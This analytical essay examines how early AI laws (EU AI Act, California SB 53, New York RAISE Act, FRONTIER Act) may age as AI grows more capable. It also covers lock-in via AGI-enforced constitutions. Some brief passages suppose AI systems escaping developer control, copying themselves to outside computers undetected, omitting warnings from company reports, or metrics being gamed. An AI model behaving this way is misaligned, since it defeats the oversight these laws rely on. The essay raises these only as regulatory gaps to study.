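Legal definitions don't explain all of this. Engineered soybeans first reached Europe in 1996, the year the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably killed people, and many Europeans had stopped trusting official assurances about food. Supermarkets then removed engineered ingredients from their own brands. From 1998 to 2004, EU governments blocked new approvals that the law allowed. American farmers had large export businesses and closer ties to the companies that sold the seeds. The same attitudes may also have led Europe to choose a stricter law, in which case the law was partly a result of the difference it seems to explain.

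England offers a better comparison, because it was subject to the same directive and ruling until Britain left the EU's legal system at the end of 2020. Parliament passed an act on "precision bred" organisms in March 2023, and the new rules for plants took effect in November 2025. Scotland and Wales kept the older approach. A government with a parliamentary majority can change a statute more easily than the EU can, because in the EU the Commission has to propose the change and both the European Parliament and most member states have to agree. Even so, England changed its rules about seven years and four months after the 2018 ruling, less than three years sooner than the EU, which will need ten years.

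The new tests are also nearly the same. The EU, England and the United States, in its 2020 rule, started from different definitions, but all chose to relax controls on plants that conventional breeding could have produced. This is what we would expect if early frameworks are soon overtaken. But a court then struck down the American rule, and the EU's will not apply until 2028.

### How long is long enough?

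Together, the two comparisons support a moderate version of the binding view. The referendums are the stronger evidence that a first choice can itself cause a difference that lasts for generations, because the outcomes of close votes are nearly random. They also show that about half of the policies that lasted a century would have been in place without the original win. Gene editing is a single case with many confounders, but it is closer to AI because the technology changed quickly and no longer fit the definitions that experts had written for an earlier version of it.

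Gene editing also complicates Freitas-Groff's explanation. Seed companies, scientists and governments paid close attention to the old rules and wanted to change them, yet the European definition still took a decade to change and the American trigger for regulation came back into force. Attention creates pressure for change, but a new rule still has to get through a legislature, or through an agency's procedures and then the courts. AI's prominence is therefore less likely to lead to quick correction than the referendum results alone would suggest.

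For AI, a ten-year delay could matter as much as a permanent rule if far more capable systems arrived before Congress replaced an early definition. The problem with that definition might also go unnoticed at first. Europe's 2001 definition caused plant breeders little trouble over CRISPR for more than a decade because CRISPR editing did not yet exist.

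## Which assumptions in today's AI laws would fail for far more capable systems

The AI laws of 2025 and 2026 also depend on definitions written for the technology of the day. Their drafters generally assumed that danger begins when a company releases a model, that training compute indicates how dangerous the model is, that tests can show what it can do, that a product has a stated purpose, and that people run the company that built it. These assumptions were reasonable for the chatbots of 2023, but some already fit the models of 2026 poorly.

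### Product-safety law for software

The EU AI Act uses a method the EU had already applied to toys, lifts and machinery. Legislators set broad safety requirements, and standards bodies write the technical details. Officials presume that a product is legal if it meets the standards. The manufacturer checks the product itself or, in riskier cases, pays an approved outside body to check it. It then adds a CE mark and can sell the product anywhere in the EU. National inspectors look for unsafe products on the market.

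In the AI Act, the "provider" of an AI system takes the manufacturer's role. The heaviest duties apply to two groups of "high-risk" systems. One is AI that serves as a safety part of a product the EU already regulates, such as a lift. The other is AI for sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants or marking exams. Whether a system falls into either group depends mainly on what it is for.

The European Commission proposed the act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT came out. A model that could rank applicants, write software and discuss an illness did not belong clearly in either group, so legislators added a separate chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. Providers must document these models. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The act presumes systemic risk when training took more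 than 10²⁵ operations, but a provider can contest this with evidence about the model's capabilities (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

The product-safety method had problems before most of the high-risk duties applied. According to the preamble of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), late standards and national governments' delays in setting up inspection systems made compliance harder than expected. The Commission proposed this revision in November 2025, and it took effect on July 27, 2026 (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*), six days before the duties for sensitive uses would have started. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, lists the new dates.

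| Subject | The 2024 act | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| AI for sensitive uses | Duties from August 2026 | Duties from December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | Duties from August 2027 | Duties from August 2028 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure it is sufficient | Companies must take steps to support it |
| AI that makes fake nude images of real people without their consent | No specific ban | Ban from December 2026 |
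| The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body | Supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model | Also supervises systems built on a model from the same corporate group, and AI in the largest online platforms |

Legislators postponed or softened several duties, kept the method and gave the agency more to do.

### How a stopgap number became law

American frontier AI laws use the higher threshold from President Biden's executive order, 10²⁶ operations. Under the order, that threshold applied only until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions for reporting. The order also set a lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and required reports on very large computing clusters. The department proposed a rule in 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order.

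By then state legislators had started using the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Senator Scott Wiener put it in SB 1047, which was vetoed, and again in its successor, SB 53 (MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*). New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing. It also covered smaller models distilled from them, meaning trained on their output (JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*). An amendment then replaced much of the act's text with California's (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). In July 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, put the threshold into a federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill has since changed, and the details below are from the July version.

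| Date | Text | Use of 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Biden's executive order | Temporary threshold for reports to the government |
| August 2024 | SB 1047, later vetoed | Threshold, together with a cost above $100 million |
| January 2025 | Trump's revocation of the order | None |
| September 2025 | SB 53 | Threshold on its own |
| December 2025 | RAISE Act, as first signed | Threshold with a cost above $100 million, plus a clause on distillation |
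| March 2026 | RAISE Act, as amended | Threshold on its own |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Threshold that a regulator may raise |

The wording shows that lawmakers copied the number. The order, both state laws and the federal bill refer to "integer or floating-point operations". The two state laws and the bill also share most of their definition of catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. But none of the three kept the order's biological threshold or its requirement to report computing clusters. The EU chose a number one tenth as large, which suggests that lawmakers could easily have settled on a different one.

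California has also given the number some protection from change. *California SB 53* (2025) requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and to align them with federal ones where that suits the law's purposes. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act's definition, the department would have to consider aligning with a number that had probably reached Congress through California's own statute.

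### What compute misses

Compute was a sensible choice in 2023 because models had generally become more capable as developers used more of it in training. Outside researchers estimate that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the order's threshold applied to developers of the next generation of models and almost nobody else. SB 53 requires its reviewers to consider whether a developer can know before training that the law will apply, whether the definition is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on all three criteria, while dangerous capabilities do badly because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The reviewers are therefore likely to favour keeping the compute threshold even if compute becomes a worse guide to danger.

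Training compute becomes a worse guide to capability as training methods improve. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train would take about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later, which is below even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

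Distillation widens the gap. If a developer trains a large model with 10²⁷ operations, and another company uses its answers to train a small one with 5 × 10²⁴, only the large model is a frontier model on a plain reading of California's SB 53, because the small one is a new model with its own training run. The original text of New York's law would have covered the small model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. The amendment that aligned New York's law with California's weakened it on this point by removing that clause.

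The FRONTIER Act lets an official in the Commerce Department raise the threshold but not lower it. The official has to choose a level that covers the dangerous models and leaves out the rest, "taking into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Those advances let developers make dangerous models with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. The restriction apparently reflects more concern about burdening companies that catch up with today's frontier than about missing a small, dangerous model.

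A fixed threshold is still useful for identifying the companies that are likely to reach a dangerous capability first, because the leading developers keep making their training runs larger and their best models will stay above 10²⁶. It is less useful for finding everyone who has that capability later. California's legislators seem to have understood this, since one of SB 53's findings is that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

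### Models that stay inside the company

Product-safety law assumes that a toy still in the factory has not yet put any children at risk. But an AI developer can use a model for months before selling it. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before release. Some models may never be released. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

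Rules that apply only when a model is released could come too late, partly because developers use their best models to build the next ones. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's scores on a set of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence (EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026)). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range for the wider speed-up in capabilities as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If internal models speed up research this much, a developer could move well past its public models before releasing another.

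All three American texts address internal use, but they ask less of a developer that never releases its model.

| Law | A model that others can use | A model that only its developer uses |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A public report by the time of release | A confidential summary of any risk assessment, normally every three months |
| RAISE Act | A public report by the time of release | The same, and the state must approve any other schedule |
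| FRONTIER Act | A public report by the time of release | The same, plus outside assessments of the largest developers and a federal power to suspend internal use |
| EU AI Act | Documentation and, for systemic risk, tests and incident reports | Unclear |

The American texts define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A developer that keeps its best model to itself therefore never has to publish the report on it. California and New York also exempt the confidential summaries from their public records laws.

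A second gap comes from revenue tests, which protect small businesses but assume that a powerful developer has customers. SB 53 requires those summaries only from "large" developers, with annual revenue above $500 million. A well-funded start-up that intended to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence would have almost no revenue, so it would owe no summary however capable its models became. The FRONTIER Act's lower threshold of $50 million over three years would exempt the start-up too. New York originally used a test based on computing, which could have covered the start-up. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, an amendment replaced that test with California's revenue test.

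Pistillo considers it an open question whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use at all. The act applies when a provider puts a system "into service", which includes using it in the EU for the provider's own purposes. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that an exemption for models used in purely internal processes does not extend to models with systemic risk. But the act does not apply to research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or prototyping before that point, as the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* shows. Developers perhaps have their best argument for exemption when they use a model to do AI research, which is also the internal use that worries safety researchers most.

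### Seventeen doublings

METR measures a model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models. The table below shows what that rate would mean for some of the delays in AI law.

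| Delay | Length | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the signing of the RAISE Act to its start date | 12.4 months | 3.4 | 11-fold |
| The EU's postponement of duties for sensitive uses | 16 months | 4.4 | 22-fold |
| The longest gap between threshold reviews under the FRONTIER Act | 24 months | 6.7 | 100-fold |
| A law that nobody amends for five years | 60 months | 16.7 | 100,000-fold |

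The last row is an illustration, not a forecast. A 100,000-fold increase on 27 hours would be about 1,400 years of full-time work. METR's earlier estimate, for 2019 to 2025, was a doubling time of about seven months. At that rate, the increase over five years would be 380-fold, to about five years of full-time work. The result depends heavily on a rate that has already changed once, but at either rate a law drafted for today's models would apply to very different ones within five years.

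ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, raises a more serious objection. Using data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, Naam calculates that, at an 80 percent success rate, estimates based on METR's trend are 33 times OpenAI's actual horizon and 41 times Google's.

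If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, it would delay the trend by only about five doublings, or 18 months. But Naam also finds that the gap is growing, so ability at real work is improving more slowly than the benchmark suggests. Lawmakers would have more time than the table implies, though Naam's data covers only a few months.

### Tests that run out

The title of METR's update also says that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), its expanded set of tasks was already nearly too easy for the best models. METR has since added longer tasks, but it needs skilled people to attempt them for comparison. A 27-hour task takes a person most of a working week, and nobody can arrange such a comparison for a task that would take decades.

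Other new tasks require judgement, and people still do better at those. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Having staff grade the designs works because they know more than the models about what makes a good evaluation. Once a model surpasses the experts who grade it, a low mark could mean either that its idea was bad or that the experts failed to understand it.

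The FRONTIER Act makes some provision for assessment methods becoming obsolete. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside assessor, which would have to explain how its methods will keep pace with the technology. The government would have to revoke the assessor's licence if technology made those methods obsolete. This rule is sensible while better methods exist, but if nobody had a method that worked, the government would have to either leave developers without a lawful assessor or keep licensing assessors whose results meant little.

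The bill's emergency power depends less on tests. The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model for up to about 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, even without a technical assessment. A longer order would require a full finding and last 90 days at a time. The government could therefore act even when nobody could measure the danger well, though the secretary would have weaker evidence to show a judge.

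### Limits based on prediction

Limiting the pace of AI also requires a way to measure capability. In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing they have adequate safeguards. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text.

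A language model gives each possible next word a probability. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the words that came next, so a lower perplexity means better prediction. Suppose a model gave four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of that is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

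Perplexity improves on training compute by reflecting better training methods as well as larger training runs. It also doesn't require a human expert to compare with the model. But Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. For instance, a developer might train a model to do worse on the agreed text without losing its other skills. Kaplan also warned that limiting perplexity would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks and can make it more capable without improving its predictions.

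Kaplan's last objection applies to any single measure, since developers have a reason to make progress in ways the measure does not count. Lawmakers could combine several measures, but the rule would then lose the simplicity that made compute attractive. Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, so the companies may find a better measure, in which case later laws would adopt one that companies designed.

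### Systems without a stated purpose

The EU's product-safety method depends on a product's intended purpose, much as American device law does. The Digital Omnibus strengthened this dependence. AI in a regulated product counts as a safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI for convenience or automation does not count merely because it is in the same machine.

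For software with one purpose, this is reasonable. The act also covers people who give general software a new purpose. An employer that adapts a general chatbot to rank job applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system, with a provider's duties. But if the employer tells a far more capable agent to run its office, the agent could decide to screen applicants itself, and the employer may not know. No person would have chosen the new purpose, so it is unclear when the duties would begin or who would owe them.

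The new ban on fake nude images partly avoids the problem. It covers systems intended to make such images, but also systems that can foreseeably and reproducibly make them and lack reasonable safeguards. A provider therefore cannot avoid the ban by describing its product as a general image tool. Legislators could write similar rules about other dangerous abilities of general-purpose models. They were able to write this one because the harm was already familiar, but people may not foresee what a far more capable system could do.

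### When people no longer make the decisions

The American frontier AI laws already cover AI that acts by itself. Their definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control, and a model acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. But the duties still belong to a company, and many of them depend on what its people know.

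The FRONTIER Act penalises a developer that "knowingly" makes an inaccurate statement in its transparency report. That rule could be hard to apply if AI agents wrote the report and left out a serious warning, and no employee read it closely. Courts have long treated some employees' knowledge as the company's, but they have no settled rule on whether information available only to an AI system counts too. SB 53 should be easier to apply because it bans materially false statements unless the developer made them in good faith and reasonably. A court could ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the agents without checking their work.

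SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers. This protection is most useful when many employees understand what their company is doing. If AI did most of the research, fewer of them would be able to notice a problem.

Incident reports have a similar weakness. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. A model that copied itself to outside computers and then did nothing visible might not qualify, unless it had deceived its developer in a way that clearly raised the risk. The FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement, but developers can still report only the incidents they detect.

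The laws should keep some force over AI-run companies as long as those companies have owners, because a company remains liable for fines whoever makes its decisions. The laws would fail more completely if a system had no owner. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a "person" as an individual, a company or another private organisation or group, and an AI system that rented its own computers would be none of these. Officials would then want to know which data centre was running it, but the three American texts require no reports from data centres. Biden's order had required reports on the largest computing clusters, but its successors omitted this requirement.

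### Which parts are likely to last

A part of a law can stay in the text after it has stopped working, as the submarine rule did.

| Part | Likely to stay in the text? | Likely to work for far more capable systems? |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | Yes, because several laws share them | Partly: compute still identifies the leading developers but misses efficient models |
| Duties | Less likely, since companies have the most reason to fight them | Publishing plans would remain possible, but testing may not |
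| Reporting channels | Yes, because they are cheap and few people object | Yes, while people or reliable monitors notice what goes wrong |
| Agencies | Very likely | Only if they can hire experts and change the rules |

Agencies seem the most durable. The EU expanded its AI Office in the same revision that postponed the main high-risk duties. New York replaced most of the RAISE Act's text in March but kept a dedicated office inside the department that regulates banks and insurers. Large developers will pay for the office, so it does not depend entirely on the state budget. Once the law takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), the office will be able to write rules and ask for further reports.

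Reporting channels may be more useful than they look, because an official who receives a risk summary every three months can learn about a new kind of danger before anyone has written a duty to prevent it. At METR's rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow by about 80 percent between two summaries and 100-fold between two reviews of the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

An agency that survives may still have to apply an old legal threshold. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power covers only frontier models, so the commerce secretary generally could not use it against a dangerous model trained with 10²⁵ operations. The exception is a later model trained largely on the output of a model already named in an order. The bill would also make this power the government's only way to stop a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, which would rule out improvised export controls like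 those officials used in June. Officials could still use such controls on the smaller model.

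## Whether capable AI would make law easier or harder to change

An out-of-date threshold does little harm if lawmakers can replace it quickly. In the cases so far, people had to notice that a rule no longer fit, write a new one and defend it. AI can now do some of this work, so old frameworks might become easier to remove. But AI systems might also enforce a law more faithfully than people ever have, and for much longer.

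### Rules drafted in twenty minutes

In December 2025 the US Department of Transportation showed more than 100 employees how Google's Gemini model could write regulations. One of them told ProPublica that the presenter expected Gemini to do 80 to 90 percent of the work. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and wanted Gemini to produce the first version in no more than 20 minutes. "We want good enough," Zerzan told a meeting in January. At the demonstration, Gemini produced a document that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, but one employee recalled that it lacked the legally binding text that goes into the Code of Federal Regulations.

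According to CDO Magazine's *DOGE's "Deregulation" AI Tool Aims to Slash 50% of Federal Regulations* (2025), the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team first led by Elon Musk, planned to use AI to help eliminate half of all federal regulations by January 2026. The software would review more than 200,000 regulations and identify those that no statute required. The Washington Post reported that the software had evaluated more than 1,000 sections of housing regulations in under two weeks, and that a housing official said it had misread the law in several places.

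Outsiders know little about what happened next. Public Citizen, a campaign group that opposes such uses of AI, found it unclear whether the housing department ever deployed SweetREX, a deregulation program that a DOGE associate built. Democracy Forward, a legal group, sued four agencies for their records on AI and deregulation. The official totals are far below DOGE's goal. OMB's *Final Accounting for Fiscal Year 2025 under EO 14192* counts 646 deregulatory actions, of which 218 changed the Code of Federal Regulations. One action can remove many rules, so these totals can't be compared directly with the goal, but the government clearly did not remove half the code. Revell (2026) reports in *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations* that the administration's 2026 plan targets 702 rules and projects savings of $1.5 trillion. None of these totals shows how much AI contributed.

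Other governments have tried similar tools. Ohio officials said AI had helped them cut 2.2 million words from the state's rules, and projected savings of $44 million by 2033. Virginia's governor ordered an AI review of all state regulations in July 2025. The United Arab Emirates set up an office to draft and amend laws with AI, and expected to make lawmaking 70 percent faster. In Britain, a program called Consult sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation into themes, and its results were close to those of officials. The British government estimated that such tools could save 75,000 days of work a year. Nearly all these savings are forecasts by the governments that use the tools.

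### What faster drafting leaves in place

AI weakens some of the causes that keep old rules in force, but not others.

| Why an old rule survives | What AI changes |
|---|---|
| Writing a replacement takes months | Drafting becomes much cheaper |
| Nobody is paying attention to the rule | Software can search an entire legal code for outdated rules |
| Officials must read thousands of comments | Sorting becomes faster, but opponents can also write more comments |
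| A legislature or president can block the change | Little |
| Companies and campaigners defend the rule | Little, and they get the same tools |
| Courts require good reasons | Little, and judges may distrust reasons that a machine wrote |

Suppose it takes four years to replace a rule: 12 months of drafting, 6 months of analysing comments, and 30 months of consultation, White House review and lawsuits. If AI made the drafting and analysis ten times as fast, those 18 months would shrink to about 2, but replacing the rule would still take about 32 months. The US Agriculture Department's attempts to replace its plant-pest trigger for engineered crops did not fail because of slow drafting.

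AI could have a larger effect on attention. Close referendum results seem to last for decades mainly because people lose interest in the issue. A campaigner who narrowly lost could have an AI agent redraft the bill every year and watch for a good moment to reintroduce it. The effect of the first result might then fade faster than it did in the twentieth century. But a trade association could use the same software to spot every threat to a clause it likes, so AI would do less to ease changes to rules with organised defenders than to rules that everyone has forgotten.

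Court review may be the hardest part of rulemaking to automate. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to analyse comments, and former officials warn that courts may overturn rules made with such help, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports a related concern that AI could make decisions harder to explain and defend. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but officials who use them will still have to show a judge why the agency acted.

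Agencies also need people who can check the drafts. ProPublica found that the Transportation Department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since President Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers. Meanwhile, agencies have sped up rulemaking without AI by skipping public comment altogether. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Agencies Lean Into Shortcuts for Public Comment Process* (2025) describes repeated decisions to do this, including when loosening limits on showerhead water flow. In the short run, whether courts accept such shortcuts may matter more than how fast agencies can draft rules.

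### Agents that obey the law

AI could also change how closely people and machines follow the law. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal orders and illegal methods, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. An official may refuse to break the law because of conscience or fear of prison, but an agent trained only to please its boss might have neither reason. Earlier scholars imagined translating a few laws into computer code, but current models can read statutes in ordinary language. An agent could therefore look up the law, check for amendments and consult a lawyer in hard cases.

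Under this proposal the law would impose duties on the agent itself without giving it all the rights of a person. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, compares this status with one that Spanish law already gives to some entities. The proposal also depends on training that works, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that current methods often fail even in the best models.

If the training worked, old legal definitions would directly constrain what machines do. A rule from the 1930s requires submarines to secure the safety of passengers and crew before sinking a merchant ship. It has had almost no effect for ninety years, but an autonomous submarine that strictly followed it and had no room for survivors could hardly ever sink a merchant ship. Governments might well exempt such submarines, but they would have to do so openly, whereas captains in the Second World War simply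 disobeyed.

The same could happen with civilian law. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) discusses a shift from selective to automated enforcement of European privacy law. Rarely enforced rules could then be applied more aggressively than legislators intended. People often make an outdated law tolerable by overlooking minor breaches, and law-following agents would remove some of that flexibility. They could also make reform take effect faster, since every agent could obey an amendment on the day it came into force, with no officials to retrain.

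Someone would have to decide what the law means for these agents, and O'Keefe and colleagues see problems with each candidate:

- **The agent.** Its own reading of the law could be radically unorthodox, and acting on it could threaten the legal order.
- **The courts, as the agent predicts them.** This ties the agent to human judges, but many rules that bind the government never reach a court. The agent would also have to ignore the chance of bribing a judge or obtaining a pardon.
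- **The president.** American presidents can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, so a law that made agents refuse some of them might intrude on that power.
- **A single judge.** One ruling could change the conduct of every agent in the country, including when the judge was wrong. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a panel of randomly chosen judges instead.

How an agent interprets the law also matters. The workshop asked whether an agent should follow a law's literal text or its purpose, a choice the courts made differently in the telephone case and the Montana case about wagons and cars. An agent that tried to predict how courts would rule would usually follow precedent, including bad precedent. It would also avoid conduct that a court would probably condemn, so judges might have fewer test cases in which to change their minds. O'Keefe and colleagues recognise that legal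 systems probably need some disobedience to evolve.

### A constitution with an AI to enforce it

Law-following agents would still obey whatever law people made next. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman consider a more permanent arrangement in *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought). They argue that an institution with artificial general intelligence (AGI) could pursue almost any fixed set of goals for millions of years. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

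In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill responds to people who expect the effects of today's choices to fade. He accepts that history has constantly changed, but thinks the main causes of that change could soon disappear. Rulers die, cannot choose their successors' values, and cannot build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes. New technologies, rebellions and foreign rivals upset their plans. He argues that advanced AI could weaken each of these causes, so the fact that past empires did not last is poor evidence about future ones.

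MacAskill describes four steps by which a dominant government could preserve a constitution.

| Step | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Give an AGI the goal of enforcing the text | Developers can reliably instil that goal, and the AGI can settle cases that the text does not foresee |
| Give it the power to enforce the text | Soldiers and police, human or robot, obey it, and no rival at home or abroad can defeat it |
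| Store copies of the original AGI in many places | No accident or attack destroys or alters them all |
| Reload the original to check later versions | The original can understand a changed world, and nobody misleads it about that world |

Storing an AI's goals looks like the easiest step, because computers can already detect and correct errors in copied files. Nobody can currently guarantee what goals an advanced model will pursue in the first place. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are more confident about storing goals and resisting attack than about preventing an AI's values from drifting as it learns. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but cannot rule out every source of drift.

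The final step is MacAskill's answer to drift. It would be like letting the Supreme Court ask James Madison what a clause meant. But Madison would need somebody to explain the internet before he could rule on it, and a biased explanation could decide the case. An institution could reduce this risk by briefing several copies differently and comparing their answers, though this would not remove a mistake that all the copies shared from the start.

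The second step is as much political as technical, because countries would have to hand over their means of force or lose control of them. MacAskill thinks a single dominant power is reasonably likely in the decades after AGI, but the argument can hold without one. Two rivals could sign a treaty and build their military and police AI to enforce it, if each could verify the other's systems. Both might want this because it would let them make promises that neither could later break.

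An enforced constitution could still allow some changes. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist all changes except those from approved sources, such as democratic votes. The constitution's revision procedure would then matter more than almost any other clause. Machines could also end up enforcing a text written long before AGI. MacAskill suggests that if the United States led the transition and built AI-run institutions on its liberal principles, the people who wrote its constitution might have shaped the very distant future.

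### Laws that expire

MacAskill's practical response is to make important commitments explicitly temporary. His *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) proposes sunset clauses for major new laws and institutions, with a term of perhaps 20 years. Thomas Jefferson went further in a letter to Madison, arguing that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. MacAskill thinks temporary rules suit questions that nobody yet knows how to answer, such as what rights AI systems should have and who should own resources in space.

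The satellite network Intelsat is MacAskill's example of success. Its founding countries signed interim agreements in 1964, began negotiating permanent ones in 1969, and brought those into force in 1973. The temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join an American-led project. The United States started with more than half the votes, but the permanent agreements capped any member at 40 percent. It therefore gave up some control when the interim agreements ended, though it still needed its partners.

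Twenty years may be too long if AI speeds up change. If one year brought as much change as ten do now, a 20-year law would span two centuries' worth. MacAskill therefore suggests that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation. This measure would share a weakness of compute thresholds, because later systems would do more with each operation.

A more basic objection is that whoever gains power under a temporary rule may control its renewal. MacAskill calls this danger "lock-in escape velocity". Leaders who secure power for 10 years could use that time to secure another 20, then 40, and so on. If they have a 10 percent chance of losing power in each period, the chance that they still hold it after ten periods (about 10,000 years) is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, and it keeps falling towards zero. But if the risk halves each period, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the chance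 that they still hold power never falls below about 81 percent. Early rules therefore eventually lose their effect if the risk stays constant, but probably never do if it keeps halving.

An expiry date therefore works only if the people who benefit from a law cannot renew it alone. A legislature could give the renewal decision to a different body or require a large majority. It could also have law-following agents stop enforcing the law on the day it lapsed, but this would fail if the same leaders could retrain the agents.

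### Which present choices would matter

| If AI mainly | Matters less now | Matters more now |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds up lawmaking | Exact thresholds and duties, because lawmakers can soon revise them | Who may revise the rules, and what reasons courts demand |
| Obeys the law as written | How often officials enforce a rule | Definitions, and who interprets them for agents |
| Enforces a lasting constitution | Most detailed regulation | Amendment procedures, expiry dates, and control of military and police AI |

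Some choices on obscure subjects could also have large effects. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 repeatedly refers to "the Moon and other celestial bodies", although those other bodies contain vastly more resources than the Moon. The treaty does not make clear which private uses of them it permits. MacAskill thinks campaigners could now, perhaps without much opposition, get a clause added to new space laws that makes claims beyond the solar system depend on international agreement. Such a clause would be harder to add once companies had ships on the way.

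The legal status of AI may come up sooner. Corporations are already legal persons, and MacAskill expects economic arguments for giving capable AI agents some of the same rights. This would again apply existing law to AI, in this case law written for organisations that people own and run. Granting rights too early could make AI systems harder to control. But if some AI systems turn out to have experiences that matter morally, refusing all rights could entrench their mistreatment, because their owners would have a strong interest in keeping them without rights.
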